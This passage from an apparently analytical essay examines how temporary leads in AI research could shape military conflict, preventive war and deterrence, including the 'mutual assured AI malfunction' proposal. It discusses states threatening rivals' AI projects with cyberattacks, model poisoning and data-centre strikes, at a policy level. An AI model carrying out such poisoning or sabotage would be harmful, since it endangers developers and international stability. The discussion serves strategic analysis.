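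| 2 times | 1.5 times | 13 | 6.5 months |
| 2 times | Old pace | 19 | 9.5 months |

If both sides double their pace, the lag halves although the difference in ability is unchanged. If the leader doubles its pace but the rival manages only 1.5 times its old pace, the lag falls slightly, from 7 months to 6.5, while the difference in ability nearly doubles. A government that watched only the lag in months could think its rival was catching up when the rival was falling further behind.

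These figures assume that each side's new pace is constant. For a lead to compound, a more advanced developer must keep improving faster than a less advanced one. This happens if better models speed up research more than the growing difficulty of new discoveries slows it. If the slowdown is larger than the speedup, the leader slows first and the rival closes the gap.

Commercial sales also weaken compounding, because a rival's researchers may be able to use the leader's best released model in their own work. A developer also needs enough computing power to run many AI researchers.

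METR's result concerns tasks with clear answers, and it is uncertain how well the acceleration carries over to messier work. Searching for software flaws is relatively similar to what METR measured, because running an exploit shows whether it works. Commanding an army is much less similar, since a general rarely finds out what would have happened under another plan. If a lead in AI research compounds, its military effects will probably appear in cyber operations first.

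### Winning before the lead runs out

Whether a lead of a few months can settle a conflict depends partly on how quickly each side fields what it develops. If a country develops a model eight months before its rival and fields it in six months, while the rival takes twelve, the country will have the model in service about 14 months (8 + 12 − 6) before the rival fields an equal one. The rival may find a countermeasure much sooner, as Russia did by jamming guided shells.

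Weisiger adds that battles between advanced armies destroy large numbers of weapons, so a force that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its drones and other equipment. Its factories would limit how intensively it could fight. Cyber operations are less limited by production, but they still require access to the right networks.

Nuclear retaliation is the greatest obstacle to a decisive victory over a major power. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each of a rival's 12 mobile missile launchers. The chance of destroying all 12 would be 0.95¹², or about 54 percent, and a single surviving launcher might still destroy a city. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting such a strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop.

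AI might change those conditions. The Modern War Institute essay describes how it could help detect submarines from tiny disturbances in the water, or locate mobile missiles more quickly. But the hiding side can use AI too, for example to operate underwater drones that imitate a submarine, or to insert false images into a satellite feed. The essay concludes that decisive leads may be short and hard to recognise at the time. A cyberattack on the rival's command system could disable many missiles at once, so the calculation for separate launchers would not apply. However, the attacker could not rehearse it on the real system, and would risk losing its own cities if it failed.

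A state can have an enormous temporary advantage and still find few ways to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not destroy the Soviet nuclear programme or stop Moscow from consolidating its control of eastern Europe. American leaders had few bombs at first, and they had political and moral reasons not to start another war.

Weisiger makes the same point about the later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to establish its preferred governments, but not because its army was too weak. A country that conquered territory with AI would still have to govern the people there, who might resist more stubbornly if they suspected that every friendly message was AI propaganda. These limits apply best to occupation, and would protect a government less well if the attacker wanted only to destroy a fleet or seize an island.

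### The temptation to act early

A temporary lead gives its holder a reason to act before it ends. In a dispute over something worth 100 to each side, the leader might have an 80 percent chance of winning it by force now, but expect to get only half in a settlement once the rival has caught up. Attacking is then worth 80 minus the leader's losses from fighting, and waiting is worth 50, so the leader gains by attacking if those losses would be less than 30.

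A rival that expects to fall behind can also gain by attacking now. If it has an even chance of winning by force, but expects only 20 from a settlement after the leader pulls ahead, it is better off attacking as long as its losses from the war would be less than 30. Sabotage usually harms the attacker less than war does, which makes it more tempting. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such shifts have sometimes started preventive wars.

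Weisiger thinks that neither side should attack, because AI will change the balance of power only modestly and a war between nuclear powers would be disastrous. If the leading side's chance of victory were 55 percent instead of 80, an attack would be worthwhile only if its losses from the war were less than 5. Governments act on what they expect, however, and Weisiger accepts that military AI could become destabilising if leaders believe claims that it will have large and immediate effects.

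Official language may therefore affect the risk. The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to avoid sweeping talk of AI wonder weapons because it could intensify nuclear competition with Russia and China. Grossman and Goldman make a related criticism of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, saying it presents the effort as a race for dominance through the most powerful model without explaining where AI would give American forces an advantage over a particular adversary.

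Persistent engagement can make a temporary lead feel less urgent, because a state that expects to renew its advantage every year need not treat any moment as its last chance to use it. But the state has to believe that it can renew its advantage. If it thinks a rival is about to gain a permanent lead, the chance to compete again next year will not reassure it much.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

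Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed turning the temptation to sabotage into a deterrent. They called it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, echoing the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that under MAIM, capable states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed about to endanger their survival. Each state would then hold back from seeking a monopoly, knowing that its rivals could wreck the attempt.

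*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes threatened measures of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The attacker could start with the least violent method and escalate if that failed.

MAIM and persistent engagement both involve getting into a rival's networks before it attacks, but they are meant to work in different ways:

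| | Persistent engagement | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop rivals' cyber operations from adding up to strategic gains | Stop rivals from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence |
| Method | Continuous action | The threat of sabotage |
| Level of force | Below armed conflict | Covert sabotage at first, missile strikes as a last resort |
| Sign of success | Rivals gain less than they would otherwise | Nobody attempts a monopoly, and nobody has to carry out the threat |

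MAIM is therefore closer to Brodie's idea of deterrence than to cyber persistence theory, but it relies partly on perishable tools. If a state has prepared access to a rival's data centres, the rival may find and remove it, especially if the state reveals the access to make its threat believable. Maintaining the threat would then require constant new intrusions, much like persistent engagement.

Those intrusions could undermine the deterrent. Lonergan cites Schelling's point that a threat must come with an assurance that the rival will be spared if it complies. Persistent engagement gives no such assurance, because it continues whatever the rival does. A company that keeps finding foreign hackers in its data centres may conclude that sabotage is coming anyway, so it might as well move faster and improve its security.

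Critics have concentrated on whether states could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples after the first Soviet nuclear test, but some senior officials still doubted that the American monopoly had ended. The Modern War Institute essay predicts no equivalent evidence for superintelligence and suggests that people may realise only gradually that it has arrived.

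METR's assessment suggests how hard the problem would be. METR's staff had Anthropic's cooperation and extensive internal data, yet they could say only that progress had probably doubled, and they would not have been surprised by a multiplier near 1.3 or 3. A foreign intelligence service would normally have much less information. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had not generally accelerated, an explanation that the unreleased models made untenable.

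The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could be catastrophic, raises further objections in *Refining MAIM*. The proposal's red lines for AI development are unclear and hard to monitor, and sabotage may not stop progress. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so if they notice crude sabotage quickly, they may lose only a little work. Subtle poisoning could waste a whole training run, but the researchers would still know how to start another. Destroying a large data centre would cause a longer delay but would carry a much greater risk of war.

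The threat could also weaken just when it was needed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier AI projects become very hard to hack, deterrence would rest on threats of missile attack alone and would be dangerously unstable. A leader could use its own AI to find and repair flaws in its data centres, so the project that most alarmed its rivals might also be the best protected. Rivals would then have a reason to attack early, while sabotage short of a missile strike still worked.

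Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states will try to stop a rival from gaining an overwhelming advantage. They think attempts at sabotage are likely with or without a formal policy, and that it is better to make them predictable. MIRI accepts the first part of this argument and credits the proposal with identifying the problem. But a tendency to sabotage produces deterrence only if each side knows what would provoke an attack and believes it can avoid one. Wildeford concludes that mutual sabotage probably won't work.

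Lonergan suggests that states may find it easier to deter particular uses of military AI than its development. Great powers have struggled to deter malicious hacking in general, but have had more success deterring specific attacks in specific circumstances. A government could, for example, threaten to retaliate if a rival used AI against its nuclear command system. It would not need to know how close the rival was to superintelligence, though it would still have to detect the intrusion and distinguish an attack from ordinary spying.
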